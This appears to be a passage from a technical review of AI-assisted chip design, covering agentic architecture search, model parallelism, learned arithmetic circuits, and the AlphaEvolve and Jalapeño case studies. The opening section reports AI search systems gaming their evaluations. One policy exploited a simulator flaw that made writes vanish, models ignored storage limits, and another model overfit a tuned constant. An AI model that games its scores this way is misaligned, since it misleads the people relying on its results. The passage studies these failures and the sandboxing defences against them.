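Any search can exploit errors in its simulator, but a search that writes code has many more ways to do so. One of ArchAgent's early policies appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, several times the real gain ArchAgent eventually achieved on the same benchmarks. The policy made some writes bypass the cache, which ChampSim does not support. A check in the code should have stopped this, but compiling the simulator for speed had removed it. The writes vanished, which freed cache space and memory bandwidth. ChampSim replays recorded memory accesses and does not compute a program's results, so the lost writes caused no wrong results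 that could have revealed the problem. Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape".

Similar problems arise when the score does not count some of the hardware a design uses. ArchAgent's prompt limited the policy's storage to 48 KB, but the language models sometimes ignored such instructions, so people had to check the finished designs. ArchAgent v2 automatically rejects designs that exceed the limit, but the language model writes the size calculation itself, so people still check the final design. Agentic Architect also has each candidate declare its storage, then uses a separate tool to estimate area and power, and rejects any candidate more than 30% above the starting design. This estimate covers the candidate's memory tables but not its logic. CriticNPU lists limits on power, memory and links between chips, but not on chip area.

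*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents an open framework for building such systems more safely. The framework can run the language model in a separate container, where the model can't alter the tests or copy a reference design. It also connects the model to RTL simulators and to synthesis software, which can report clock rate and area.

A search can overfit its tests even with better tools. In one CHIA experiment, a language model edited a fast processor simulator to match the RTL of a real design. The simulator's error was within 3% on the training programs and just under 7% on hidden ones. In one round, the model added a constant tuned to a single training program, and accuracy on one of the hidden programs fell sharply.

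In another experiment, Claude rewrote parts of a processor's RTL to raise its clock rate. The changes doubled the rate from about 47 to 95 MHz on an open 130-nanometre manufacturing process, and cost $202 in model fees. The processor still ran 25 trillion instructions of benchmark programs correctly, though it completed about 3% fewer instructions per cycle. But when Cui and colleagues synthesised the same designs for a commercial 16-nanometre process, only the first change helped. They could not use that process to guide the search because its confidential data is not allowed to be sent to public models. A company such as OpenAI, which uses its own models in chip design, may be able to avoid this restriction.

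## Dividing a model across many chips

A mapping describes how one chip runs one layer, but a large model needs many chips. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take about 288 years on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. Software therefore has to assign work to each chip, and the chips have to exchange data over links much slower than their own memory.

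### Four ways to divide a model

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. After each batch, the chips add up the gradients (the corrections to the weights) from all the copies, so that every copy makes the same update.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. In the feed-forward part, each chip holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It can compute both products without exchanging data, but its result is only a partial sum, so the chips then have to add their results together. This exchange is known as an all-reduce. Attention needs another one.
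- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a stage, which is a run of consecutive layers. The chip sends the output of its last layer to the next stage, and during training it gets gradients back.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer on different chips. Each token's data travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Any chip may have to exchange data with any other.

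The amounts of data sent differ greatly. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, and passes 8,192 numbers per token from layer to layer. Each copy of the model occupies 32 chips in four pipeline stages of eight chips each, and tensor parallelism splits every matrix across the eight chips in a stage. Each copy processes 12 microbatches (small parts of a batch) of 2,048 tokens each before the weights change. With 16-bit numbers, each chip sends roughly the following amounts per batch.

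| Form | What a chip sends | How often | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor | partial sums | four times per layer for every microbatch | 56 GB |
| Data | gradients | once per batch | 9 GB |
| Pipeline | outputs and gradients at the stage boundaries | twice per microbatch | 0.8 GB |

Narayanan and colleagues keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fast, and use pipeline parallelism between servers. With this rule and a few others, they trained a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 A100 GPUs at 52% of peak speed. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the throughput.

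### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipelines send little data, but they leave chips idle at the start and end of each batch. Call the time one stage needs for one microbatch a step. With 4 stages, the last stage waits three steps for its first microbatch. With 12 microbatches, the batch takes 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 steps, and each stage works for 12 of them:

idle share = (4 − 1) / (12 + 4 − 1) = 20%

Narayanan and colleagues divide the same idle time by the 12 working steps, which gives 25%.

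More microbatches would reduce the idle share, but their number depends on the batch size. If a company uses four times as many chips to run four times as many copies of the model on the same batch, each pipeline gets only 3 microbatches and is idle half the time. In a similar example from *PipeFill* (2024), a model with 40 billion weights has 60% lower throughput per GPU on about 8,000 GPUs than on 1,000, though training still finishes more than three times as fast. Giving each chip two shorter runs of layers instead of one long one halves the idle time but doubles the traffic between stages.

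### Learning placements from measured run times

Early work on automating the division considered a simpler problem, device placement, in which each operation runs whole on one device. Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network at Google to choose the devices. It receives a list of operations, with each one's type, output size and connections, and assigns each one to a device. The model being placed then runs for ten steps with that placement, and the measured time determines the reward. A placement that runs out of memory counts as very slow.

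A translation network had 22,097 operations, too many for the recurrent network to place individually, so the researchers grouped them by hand into 280. Assigning each group to one of four GPUs or a CPU still allows about 10¹⁹⁶ placements. The learned placement ran 20.6% faster per step than one designed by experts, and it reduced a full training run from 230 hours to 166. For an image classifier on four GPUs, the gain per step was 19%. In three of the six settings, the best placement the method found put everything on a single GPU.

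The search took 12 to 27 hours on up to 160 machines with four GPUs each. On 160 machines, even a 12-hour search uses 7,680 GPU-hours. The better placement saved about 255 GPU-hours in one training run of the translation network, so it would take about 30 such runs to save as much GPU time as the search used. A later version by the same group needed only about 12 GPU-hours for a translation network, but it also had to start again for every new network.

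Two projects from 2019 tried to train policies that could be reused on new networks. *Placeto* (Addanki, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy that starts from any placement and improves it one group of operations at a time. A graph neural network describes each group by its neighbours, so the same policy can handle unfamiliar networks of a similar kind without retraining. Placeto needed up to 6.1 times fewer training steps than the earlier method, and it trained in a simulator instead of on real machines.

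In *GDP*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2019) trained one policy on several kinds of network and had it place all the operations at once. When they trained it on one network at a time, the networks ran on average 16% faster than with human placements and 9.2% faster than with the earlier learned method, and training converged 15 times as fast. A policy trained on other networks could adapt to a new one in less than a minute and beat the human placements on all six networks tested.

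GDP largely solved the problem of how much computation the search needed, but device placement itself was too limited. Most language models are a chain of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's output. If each layer runs whole on one chip and the batch is not split into microbatches, only one chip works at a time. With four stages and one microbatch, the pipeline formula shows that chips are idle 75% of the time, however good the placement.

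### From reinforcement learning to solvers

*Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Zaharia and Aiken, 2018) presents FlexFlow, which can also split individual operations by training example, by position in an image or by weights. FlexFlow times each distinct type and size of operation once, which takes tens of milliseconds. A simulator then uses these measurements and the speeds of the links between chips to calculate the timeline of any plan. The search changes the plan for one randomly chosen operation at a time, and the simulator recalculates only the affected part of the timeline.

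On four GPUs, FlexFlow's plans had 3.4 to 3.8 times the throughput of the placements that Mirhoseini and colleagues published. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher throughput to FlexFlow's extra ways of dividing the work, so the comparison is weak evidence about random search versus reinforcement learning. The search took 14 to 40 seconds on one machine, but with 64 GPUs, the search for a translation network took more than half an hour. Although the simulator's times were off by up to 30%, it ranked the plans for each network and set of chips correctly.

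If simple measurements can predict a plan's running time, a solver can use the same calculation to choose a plan. Tarnawski, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020) did this in *Efficient Algorithms for Device Placement of DNN Graph Operators*, using integer and dynamic programming to find the best plan under their cost model. Their best divisions were on average 1.46 times as good as those of experts, as judged by that model.

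*Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to data, tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism together, dividing the problem into two levels.

At the inner level, an integer program decides how to split every operation in one stage across a given group of chips. Each way of splitting an operation has a communication cost, c, and requires its inputs to be laid out across the chips in a certain way. If the previous operation leaves its output in a different layout, converting it costs a further amount, R. The solver picks one option per operation:

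minimise Σ c(option for v) + Σ R(option for u, option for v)

The first sum covers all operations v, and the second covers all pairs in which v uses the output of u. The formula omits arithmetic because every option divides the heavy operations evenly.

At the outer level, dynamic programming cuts the model into stages and assigns a group of chips to each. If stage i takes time tᵢ per microbatch and there are B microbatches, the batch takes:

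total time = Σ tᵢ + (B − 1) × slowest tᵢ

With 4 equal stages and 12 microbatches, this gives the 15 steps from the earlier example. The program sets a limit on the slowest stage, finds the division with the lowest sum within that limit, and repeats this for other limits. This is fast because the best way to divide, for example, the last 20 layers among 16 chips doesn't depend on how the earlier layers are divided.

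The group tested Alpa on up to 64 V100 GPUs in eight servers. On GPT-3-style models, it matched or slightly beat Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, even after the group tuned Megatron-LM's settings by grid search. On mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed on two servers and 9.7 times as fast on four. DeepSpeed had no pipeline parallelism for these models, so much of its traffic had to cross the slow links between servers. Planning for the largest GPT model took 40 minutes. Nearly all of that time went to compiling and timing candidate stages, and the dynamic program took 1.65 seconds.

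Alpa's plans for GPT gave every stage the same number of layers, as an engineer would. Its search was more useful for Wide-ResNet, an image classifier whose layers differ greatly. On 32 GPUs, Alpa's plan for Wide-ResNet was 1.6 times as fast as one with the same number of layers in every stage.

Structured optimisation displaced pure reinforcement learning because it uses what engineers already know about running time. For example, the time a transfer takes is its size divided by the bandwidth. A solver has this formula built in, while a reinforcement-learning policy trained only on the total time of each plan needs thousands of trials to learn it. However, none of these experiments tested reinforcement learning with the same options and the same fast cost model, so they don't show that it is a worse search method.

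### Parallelisation in 2025 and 2026

Yin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Shard*, came closer to such a test. For language-model inference on simulated H100s, their policy chooses the degrees of tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism, the batch size, and how to split each of 12 operations. Within 4,000 simulations, it found plans with up to 3.5 times the throughput of those from simulated annealing. But annealing was a weak baseline, and did worse than a random walk in five of six tests. Yin and colleagues also tried every combination of the other settings while splitting each operation in Megatron-LM's standard way. The learned plans beat the best of these by at most 6%.

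That small margin helps explain why production software still relies heavily on rules. Yin and colleagues describe the parallelisation in Megatron-LM and in Google's XLA and GSPMD compilers as heuristic or rule-based. With GSPMD, an engineer marks how to split some of the arrays and the compiler works out the rest. According to *ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), engineers still often choose those splits by trial and error.

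Search is easier to automate for inference, where operators often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. *AIConfigurator* (2026) estimates the speed of each possible configuration separately for the two phases, with a correction for sending the key-value cache from one group to the other. It then searches for the best number of workers in each group. For example, if one prefill worker can handle six requests a second and one decode worker can handle two, the operator needs three decode workers for every prefill worker.

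The ASAP system that Ding and colleagues built at Google uses language-model agents to configure training jobs. One agent reads performance measurements and identifies the bottleneck. Another consults past optimisations and a knowledge base adapted from *How To Scale Your Model*, then proposes three new configurations. The researchers tested ASAP on three TPU jobs that human experts had already improved, and each time it proposed the experts' configuration. In one job, memory bandwidth was the bottleneck because every chip held a full copy of the model, and splitting the model four ways raised throughput by a factor of 1.43. Another job became 2.58 times as fast, but that figure includes the effect of a larger batch. The solution to the third job was already in the system's database, so only the other two are evidence that the agents can work out a good division themselves, and they did not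 improve on the experts in either.

### Choosing the network too

Designers can choose the speed of the links between chips, but how fast the links need to be depends on how software divides the model. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model runs on the 1,000 TFLOP/s chips from the roofline example. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip needs at least 0.45 milliseconds to compute its share of one layer for 2,048 tokens, and it must send 117 MB. If its links carry less than about 260 GB/s, communication takes longer than the arithmetic. If the same eight chips form a pipeline, each one computes ten layers in 36 milliseconds and sends 34 MB, so 1 GB/s is enough.

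A designer who assumed pipelines would therefore see little reason to include fast links, but a pipeline does not produce a single user's answer any faster, because each token has to pass through all the stages in turn. Reading the 8-bit weights takes 17.5 milliseconds per token in a pipeline of any length, the same as on a single chip. With eight-way tensor parallelism, the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time, which takes 2.2 milliseconds plus communication time.

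The number of chips that share fast links, often called the size of the scale-up domain, limits how far tensor and expert parallelism can spread before their traffic reaches slower links. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on GPT models, plans without pipelining performed poorly on more than 16 GPUs, because only the eight GPUs within each server had fast links. OpenAI had to choose the size of these domains for Jalapeño, and Google had to choose the network topologies for its TPU 8 generation.

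*ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, October 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents choose the chips together with the links within each domain and the network between domains. A planning agent proposes a cluster made of several partitions, each with its own type of chip, networks, share of the power and role, such as prefill or decode. Three specialist agents advise it on the chips and the two levels of network. The system uses formulas to calculate the design's speed and identify the main bottleneck, and the planner then revises the design. Gupta and colleagues built an unrelated system of the same name, based on AlphaEvolve.

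The task was to design a 1-megawatt cluster for a mix of AI and scientific programs. The score was the average speed-up over an H100 cluster with the same power.

| Search method | Evaluations | Runs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with gpt-oss-120B | 100 | 1 | 1.93 |
| Agents with gpt-oss-120B | 50 | 2 | 1.71 |
| Agents with Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Hill climbing | 100 | 1 | 1.65 |
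| Hill climbing | 50 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Random search | 100 | 1 | 1.51 |

In the best run, the agents passed hill climbing's final score at evaluation 18 and reached 1.93 at about evaluation 36. With so few runs, that lead could be partly luck. It also depends heavily on the language model; with Gemma, the agents' designs were worse than the plain H100 cluster.

Part of the gain over the H100 cluster comes from newer B200 chips rather than from the mix of hardware. AI workloads sped up less than some of the scientific programs. Training ran 1.72 times as fast and serving 1.67 times, compared with 4.76 times for a solver limited by memory bandwidth. The designs typically combined a large group of GPUs with small specialised partitions for decode or scientific solvers, which often used 2% to 10% of the power. A Fourier transform gained least, at 1.37 times, and it requires every chip to exchange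 data with every other, as expert parallelism does. Emani and Manjusha recommend more than 200 GB/s of network bandwidth per chip for such traffic. Their formulas leave out congestion in the network switches and the time to send key-value caches from prefill to decode chips, so they may overestimate the performance of designs that put the two phases on different hardware.

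## Arithmetic circuits designed by learning systems

Architects decide how many multiply-add units an accelerator has, but they usually let synthesis software choose the gates inside each unit. A 128-by-128 systolic array has 16,384 of these units, so even a small saving in each one adds up. Each unit contains at least two adders, one that completes the multiplication and one that adds the product to the running sum. Researchers have concentrated on adders because they are hard to make both small and fast.

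### How a parallel prefix adder works

When people add on paper, each column has to wait for the carry from the column to its right. A parallel prefix adder avoids most of this waiting. For each bit position i of the inputs a and b, it first computes two signals:

- generate: gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ (the position produces a carry by itself)
- propagate: pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ (the position passes on a carry if it receives one)

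A block of neighbouring positions has the same two signals. If a block with signals (G, P) lies directly to the left of a block with signals (G′, P′), the two together have:

(G, P) ∘ (G′, P′) = (G OR (P AND G′), P AND P′)

The combined block generates a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes the carry on. For example, when adding 7 + 1, or 0111 + 0001 in binary, position 0 generates a carry, and positions 1 and 2 propagate it. Together, positions 1 and 2 have G = 0 and P = 1, so adding position 0 to the block gives G = 0 OR (1 AND 1) = 1. A carry enters position 3, and the result is 1000, or 8.

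The carry out of position i is the G signal of the block from i down to 0. The operator ∘ is associative, so an adder can group the positions in many ways as long as it keeps their order. Each grouping gives a different graph, in which every node applies the operator once. For 8 bits, a serial chain extends the block by one position at a time and has 7 nodes and a depth of 7. A Sklansky tree doubles the length of the blocks at each level, so it has a depth of only 3, but it needs 12 nodes. More depth tends to make the adder slower, and more nodes tend to make it larger. *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that the number of nodes plus the depth is at least 2n − 2 for n bits. For 8 bits this minimum is 14, which the serial chain reaches and the Sklansky tree exceeds by one.

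The counts are only a rough guide to the finished circuit's speed and area. In the 8-bit Sklansky tree, one node feeds four others, which slows it down. Synthesis software compensates by enlarging gates, duplicating them or adding buffers, all of which take up area. The input bits may also arrive at different times. In a multiplier, the middle columns have the most bits to add up, so they reach the final adder last, and a regular tree may not suit that pattern.

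### PrefixRL

In *PrefixRL* (2022), a group at Nvidia trained a reinforcement learning system to design prefix graphs, rewarding it based on the area and delay of the synthesised circuit. Nvidia's blog post *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the main steps.

1. The program represents the adder as a grid. The cell in row i and column j records whether the graph has a node for the block from bit i down to bit j. Every adder needs the input bits and the final carries, which leaves 21 optional cells for 8 bits and 1,953 for 64 bits.
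2. The agent adds or removes one node.
3. The program makes the graph legal again. Every node needs two parents whose blocks join to form its own, so the program adds any that are missing.
4. A generator turns the graph into gates, and a synthesis tool optimises them. This takes about 35 seconds for a 64-bit adder.
5. The agent's reward is the improvement in area and delay.

Suppose the agent starts from the 8-bit serial chain and adds a node for bits 7 to 4. That node needs one for bits 6 to 4, which needs one for bits 5 to 4, so the program adds both. The carries out of positions 5, 6 and 7 can now each combine one of the new blocks with the block for bits 3 to 0. This single action changes the graph from 7 nodes and a depth of 7 to 10 nodes and a depth of 4. The circuit still adds correctly because legalisation keeps every node's block complete.

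The agent learns by Q-learning. A convolutional network reads the grid and predicts two Q-values for each possible action, which estimate how much area and delay will improve from then on. The agent weighs the two and mostly picks the action with the highest total. Training moves each Q-value towards:

reward + γ × Q-value of the best next action

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An action that makes the circuit worse at first can still have a high Q-value if it leads to a better circuit later. Nvidia trained separate agents with different weights for area and delay to trace the Pareto frontier.

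According to Zuo and colleagues, training for a 64-bit adder took more than 500,000 steps. Running that many syntheses in sequence, at 35 seconds each, would take about 200 days. Nvidia ran them in parallel, with 256 CPUs for each GPU, and stored the results so it could reuse them if the same graph came up again. The 64-bit training still took over 32,000 GPU-hours, which implies about 8 million CPU-hours if the CPUs were always busy.

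*PrefixRL* reports up to 16.0% less area than earlier prefix adders at the same delay for 32 bits, and up to 30.2% less for 64 bits. For a chip company, the more useful comparison is with the adder its usual software would produce. At the same delay, the learned adders were up to 25% smaller than a 64-bit adder from a leading design tool, which Nvidia does not name.

Nvidia says that its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, but it does not report the saving for the whole chip. Nvidia's post gives the area of one learned 64-bit adder as 31.4 square micrometres, which allows a rough estimate. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, and each was 25% smaller than the alternative, they would save about 0.14 mm² in total, less than 0.02% of the 814 mm² area of the H100, the main Hopper chip. Even if the circuits were ten times as large, the saving would be under 0.2%.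 The H100 also performs about a quarter of a million 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, so most of its multipliers evidently contain none of these circuits. A faster adder could still matter if it removed a bottleneck that limited the clock rate, but Nvidia does not report such a case.

### Later methods with equal budgets

In *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers later used a generative model called a variational autoencoder, which compresses each adder's grid into a list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the grid from them. A second network predicts the adder's cost from the same numbers. The search starts from good known adders, uses gradient descent on their numbers to lower the predicted cost, then converts the results back into grids and synthesises them. It retrains both networks on the larger dataset and repeats. A penalty keeps the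 search close to adders already in the dataset, because the cost predictions are unreliable elsewhere.

Song and colleagues gave each method fewer than 70,000 simulations to design a 64-bit adder. CircuitVAE and a plain genetic algorithm both beat PrefixRL at all three weightings of area and delay. Reaching the quality of PrefixRL's best adder took PrefixRL 2.7 to 3.4 times as many simulations as it took CircuitVAE.

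Zuo and colleagues ran a second comparison, in which the less significant half of the input bits arrived early and each learned baseline could sample 5,000 designs. They reimplemented PrefixRL and CircuitVAE. The table gives the area of the best 64-bit adder in each test, using a balanced weighting for the first test. Delays differ by only about 2% within each column, but the columns can't be compared because the test conditions differ.

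| Method | Song and colleagues (µm²) | Zuo and colleagues (µm²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PrefixRL | 650 | 1,078 |
| Genetic algorithm | 598 | – |
| CircuitVAE | 572 | 1,074 |
| PrefixGPT, a transformer that generates adders | – | 1,051 |
| Tree search | – | 1,045 |
| PrefixAgent | – | 938 |

CircuitVAE's adder was 12% smaller than PrefixRL's in the first test but less than 1% smaller in the second. This may be because the second test allowed far fewer samples and started CircuitVAE from PrefixRL's designs. The tree search comes from *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs*, which reports up to 26% less delay and 30% less area than PrefixRL. In Zuo and colleagues' test, the tree search's area advantage over PrefixRL was 3%.

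Most successors beat PrefixRL on 64-bit adders with the same number of samples, though sometimes only slightly. But both tests stopped well short of the 500,000 steps in PrefixRL's original training. The tests are good evidence that PrefixRL uses simulations inefficiently, but weaker evidence that it would produce worse adders in the end.

PrefixAgent is the only one of these methods that uses a language model. The earlier *PrefixLLM* (2024) had a language model write out the whole graph as text, but Zuo and colleagues could not get valid new designs from it for adders wider than 16 bits. PrefixAgent's model first designs only the backbone, the tree that computes the carry out of the top bit. For 16 bits, this reduces the number of options from about 10⁴⁸ to under 10 million. A program fills in the other carries with few extra nodes, and the model then makes local changes to the slowest paths,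 using feedback from the synthesis tool.

The model learned to design backbones from examples that Zuo and colleagues generated with a conventional search. They used a program that applies the associative law in every possible way, selected good backbones using a simple delay formula, and recorded the changes that led to them. Without this training, the model's 64-bit adder had an area of 1,106 µm², larger than PrefixRL's. The model's advantage therefore comes largely from imitating the search. None of the baselines ran that search directly and then refined its results, which would have shown what the language model adds.

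Zuo and colleagues also tested how much a better adder helps an accelerator. With a commercial design tool, their adders were 3% to 6% smaller than the tool's own. They put two of these adders into each of the 256 processing elements of a systolic array. The array's area fell by 2.4% with 8-bit numbers and 1.6% with 16-bit numbers, and its delay fell by less than 1%. With open-source tools, the delay fell by 7% and 10%, probably because those tools' default adders are weaker.

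### Multipliers

The rest of a multiply-add unit offers more to optimise. To multiply two 16-bit integers, a circuit first combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which gives 256 partial products arranged in columns. A compressor tree reduces each column to at most two bits. Its main component, the full adder, takes three bits from one column and returns one bit to that column and one to the next. A prefix adder then sums the two remaining rows.

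*AC-Refiner* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to design the compressor tree and the final adder. A second network steers each denoising step towards designs with better predicted quality, and a program then repairs any rule violations. The diffusion model's 16-bit compressor trees needed 2 repair steps on average, compared with 3,757 for those from a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder's 32-bit designs could not be repaired, so CircuitVAE's approach is hard to extend from adders to whole multipliers.

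With 3,000 synthesis runs each, the diffusion model's multipliers had up to 15% less delay and up to 10% less area than those from the reinforcement-learning method behind the tree search above. Xue and colleagues also built systolic arrays with both sets of multipliers. When the goal was to balance area and delay, the 16-bit array with the diffusion model's multipliers had 11% less delay but was 3% larger.

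In *RTLScout*, Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on an open-weight language model rewrite a 16-bit floating-point multiplier. The agent restructures the code and marks parts for a logic optimiser to simplify. A program then tries classical adders and compressor trees from a library, and the optimiser makes a long final pass over the best designs. The table gives the smallest area and the shortest delay, which come from different designs.

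| Method | Smallest area (µm²) | Shortest delay (ps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting design | 116 | 1,530 |
| Logic optimiser alone | 89 | 1,000 |
| Full method | 77 | 949 |

The full method reduced area by 34% and delay by 38%, but the logic optimiser achieved most of this without a language model. The agent and the library of classical circuits together reduced area by a further 13% and delay by a further 5%. Arnold and colleagues checked every reported multiplier from the main experiment on all 4.3 billion possible pairs of 16-bit inputs. Checking every pair is not possible for 32-bit inputs, because the number of pairs is the square of that figure.

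Some circuits are inexact on purpose because small errors may be acceptable in exchange for lower power or area. *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) describes a language-model search for inexact 8-bit multipliers. The search found better trade-offs between error and area than those in a well-known library of evolved designs.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit for a TPU

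In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, the language-model system behind ArchAgent, had rewritten an arithmetic circuit in the matrix-multiplication unit of a TPU, Google's commercial accelerator. The circuit was already highly optimised, and the aim was to reduce its area and power without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's code in Verilog, a standard language for RTL, to remove unnecessary bits. For example, if a value can never exceed 1,000, 10 bits are enough to hold it, and any further bits waste gates and wires. Google has not published the circuit or said which bits AlphaEvolve removed.

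Rewriting code freely can easily introduce mistakes, which PrefixRL avoids through its legalisation step. Google DeepMind therefore required AlphaEvolve's version to pass tests confirming that it still worked correctly, and TPU designers validated the change before Google included it in an upcoming TPU. However, the synthesis software that Google runs later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Engineers still benefit from having the simpler code earlier.

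Google has since made stronger claims. In December 2025, Google Cloud said that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits. In May, Google DeepMind described the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In the same post, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) repeated the claim in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

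Dean may have been describing either the 2025 rewrite or a newer circuit. Removing unnecessary bits hardly seems counterintuitive, which suggests he meant a newer one. The public evidence shows that Google uses AlphaEvolve in TPU design but not how much its circuits improve the chips, because none of these posts gives the area or power saved.

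## How AI developers design their own chips

OpenAI has said more than Google about how AI helped design its hardware. It presented its first accelerator, Jalapeño, in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. The chip runs language models but is not designed to train them. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it performs 13.4 PFLOP/s (13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) on 4-bit MXFP4 numbers and has 216 GiB of HBM with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s.

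In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the architecture of its Jalapeño chip as its own. Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies, turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) similarly attributes the core design to OpenAI and says Broadcom helped with connectivity.

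### Jalapeño's architecture

When designing the Jalapeño chip, OpenAI's engineers concentrated on the time it spends waiting for data. At its fastest, Jalapeño generates a token with gpt-oss-120B every 0.69 milliseconds. The model has 36 layers, so each layer gets about 19 microseconds, and a 5-microsecond wait per layer would use up about a quarter of the time. More memory bandwidth would not shorten these waits.

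On a GPU, a core's request for data passes through a memory system that serves the whole chip, which adds delay. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), explains that GPUs hide this delay by giving each core a lot of work at once, which is hard to do with small batches. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives each group of cores a short path to its own slice of HBM, and software places the weights and the key-value cache in the slice next to the cores that will use them.

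The cores still have to exchange some data, such as partial sums. Jalapeño has a dedicated on-chip network for such collective operations and a general network for other traffic. Most of these exchanges are known in advance, so software can overlap them with arithmetic.

The matrix engine is a weight-stationary systolic array, as in a TPU, but it can work on smaller matrix shapes. If one dimension of a matrix is 160, an array 128 units wide needs two passes and fills only 62.5% of its positions, while an array 32 units wide needs five passes and fills all of its positions. FAST's simulated chips for EfficientNet also had smaller arrays than the TPU, although there the poorly fitting shapes came from depthwise convolutions.

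Most accelerators have a scratchpad, but Jalapeño's cores have a cache. The cores can also execute instructions out of order, so one delayed piece of data need not hold up all later instructions. This avoids some of the fixed delays of explicit transfers, but the data must be on their way before a core needs them. Shan and colleagues consider this less predictable and harder for a programmer to reason about, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* makes the same point. According to both, OpenAI's solution is to have its coding agent, Codex, look for good prefetching patterns for each kernel. The design therefore relies at least partly on AI to program it well.

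OpenAI also decided to run prefill and decode on the same chips, although many operators separate them. Suppose an operator assigns 50 chips to each phase, demand is enough to fill all 100, and then the work shifts to 70% prefill. The prefill chips can handle only 50/70, or 71%, of the requests, while more than half of the decode chips sit idle. Separate pools also require sending each request's key-value cache from one chip to another. With one pool, any chip can take the next request, and the parts of the chip that a phase doesn't need can be switched off to save power. Shan and colleagues think separate pools can still be the better choice when demand is large, stable and predictable, and they note that Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs benefit considerably from the separation.

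Each chip has 600 GB/s of bandwidth to the other 127 chips in its rack, and another 200 GB/s to a domain of 2,048 chips in 16 racks. OpenAI intends the faster links for tensor parallelism and the slower ones for expert parallelism. Shan and colleagues estimate that these networks make up only about 10% of the system's cost. The networks can accommodate models with 10 to 20 trillion weights.

### What AI contributed before tape-out

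OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI explored implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and optimised arithmetic circuits. It doesn't credit AI with the memory slices, the collective network or the decision to use one chip for both phases. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, attributes the architecture to close work with the company's researchers and describes how the team fitted it to their kernels, memory traffic and serving patterns.

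The shorter loops mattered because OpenAI's engineers started building before they had finished a specification. They simulated workloads, wrote the hardware code, measured the resulting circuits, checked them and revised the design. According to ServeTheHome, they used an internal AI model with XLS, a hardware description language, and were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL. Each late change has to pass verification again, so faster verification gives a team more time to revise the design. OpenAI has not said how many hours the models saved.

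The circuits are easier to assess because there are published figures, though these differ between sources. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the vector units by 8% and of the matrix units by 10%. ServeTheHome's account of the slides also gives 10% for the matrix unit, and adds a 56% gain on a 16-bit multiplier without specifying whether this refers to area, power or speed. OpenAI published further estimates in November in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), reports them as about 13% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix units.

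The accounts agree on the matrix units but not the vector units. The November figures refer to standard-cell area, which counts logic gates and registers but not large memories. A 13% cut in the cells could be an 8% cut in the whole unit if the cells made up about 60% of it. This explanation is only a guess, and OpenAI may instead have revised its estimate. The November figure is better to use because it is more recent and more precisely defined.

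OpenAI's models changed the adders, the multipliers, the logic that converts between number formats, and how the work is divided into clock cycles. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one cycle instead of two. Part of that saving probably came from removing the registers that held the half-finished product between cycles. A new adder was also about 15% smaller and still took two cycles. In the matrix units, the models redesigned the circuits for low-precision dot products.

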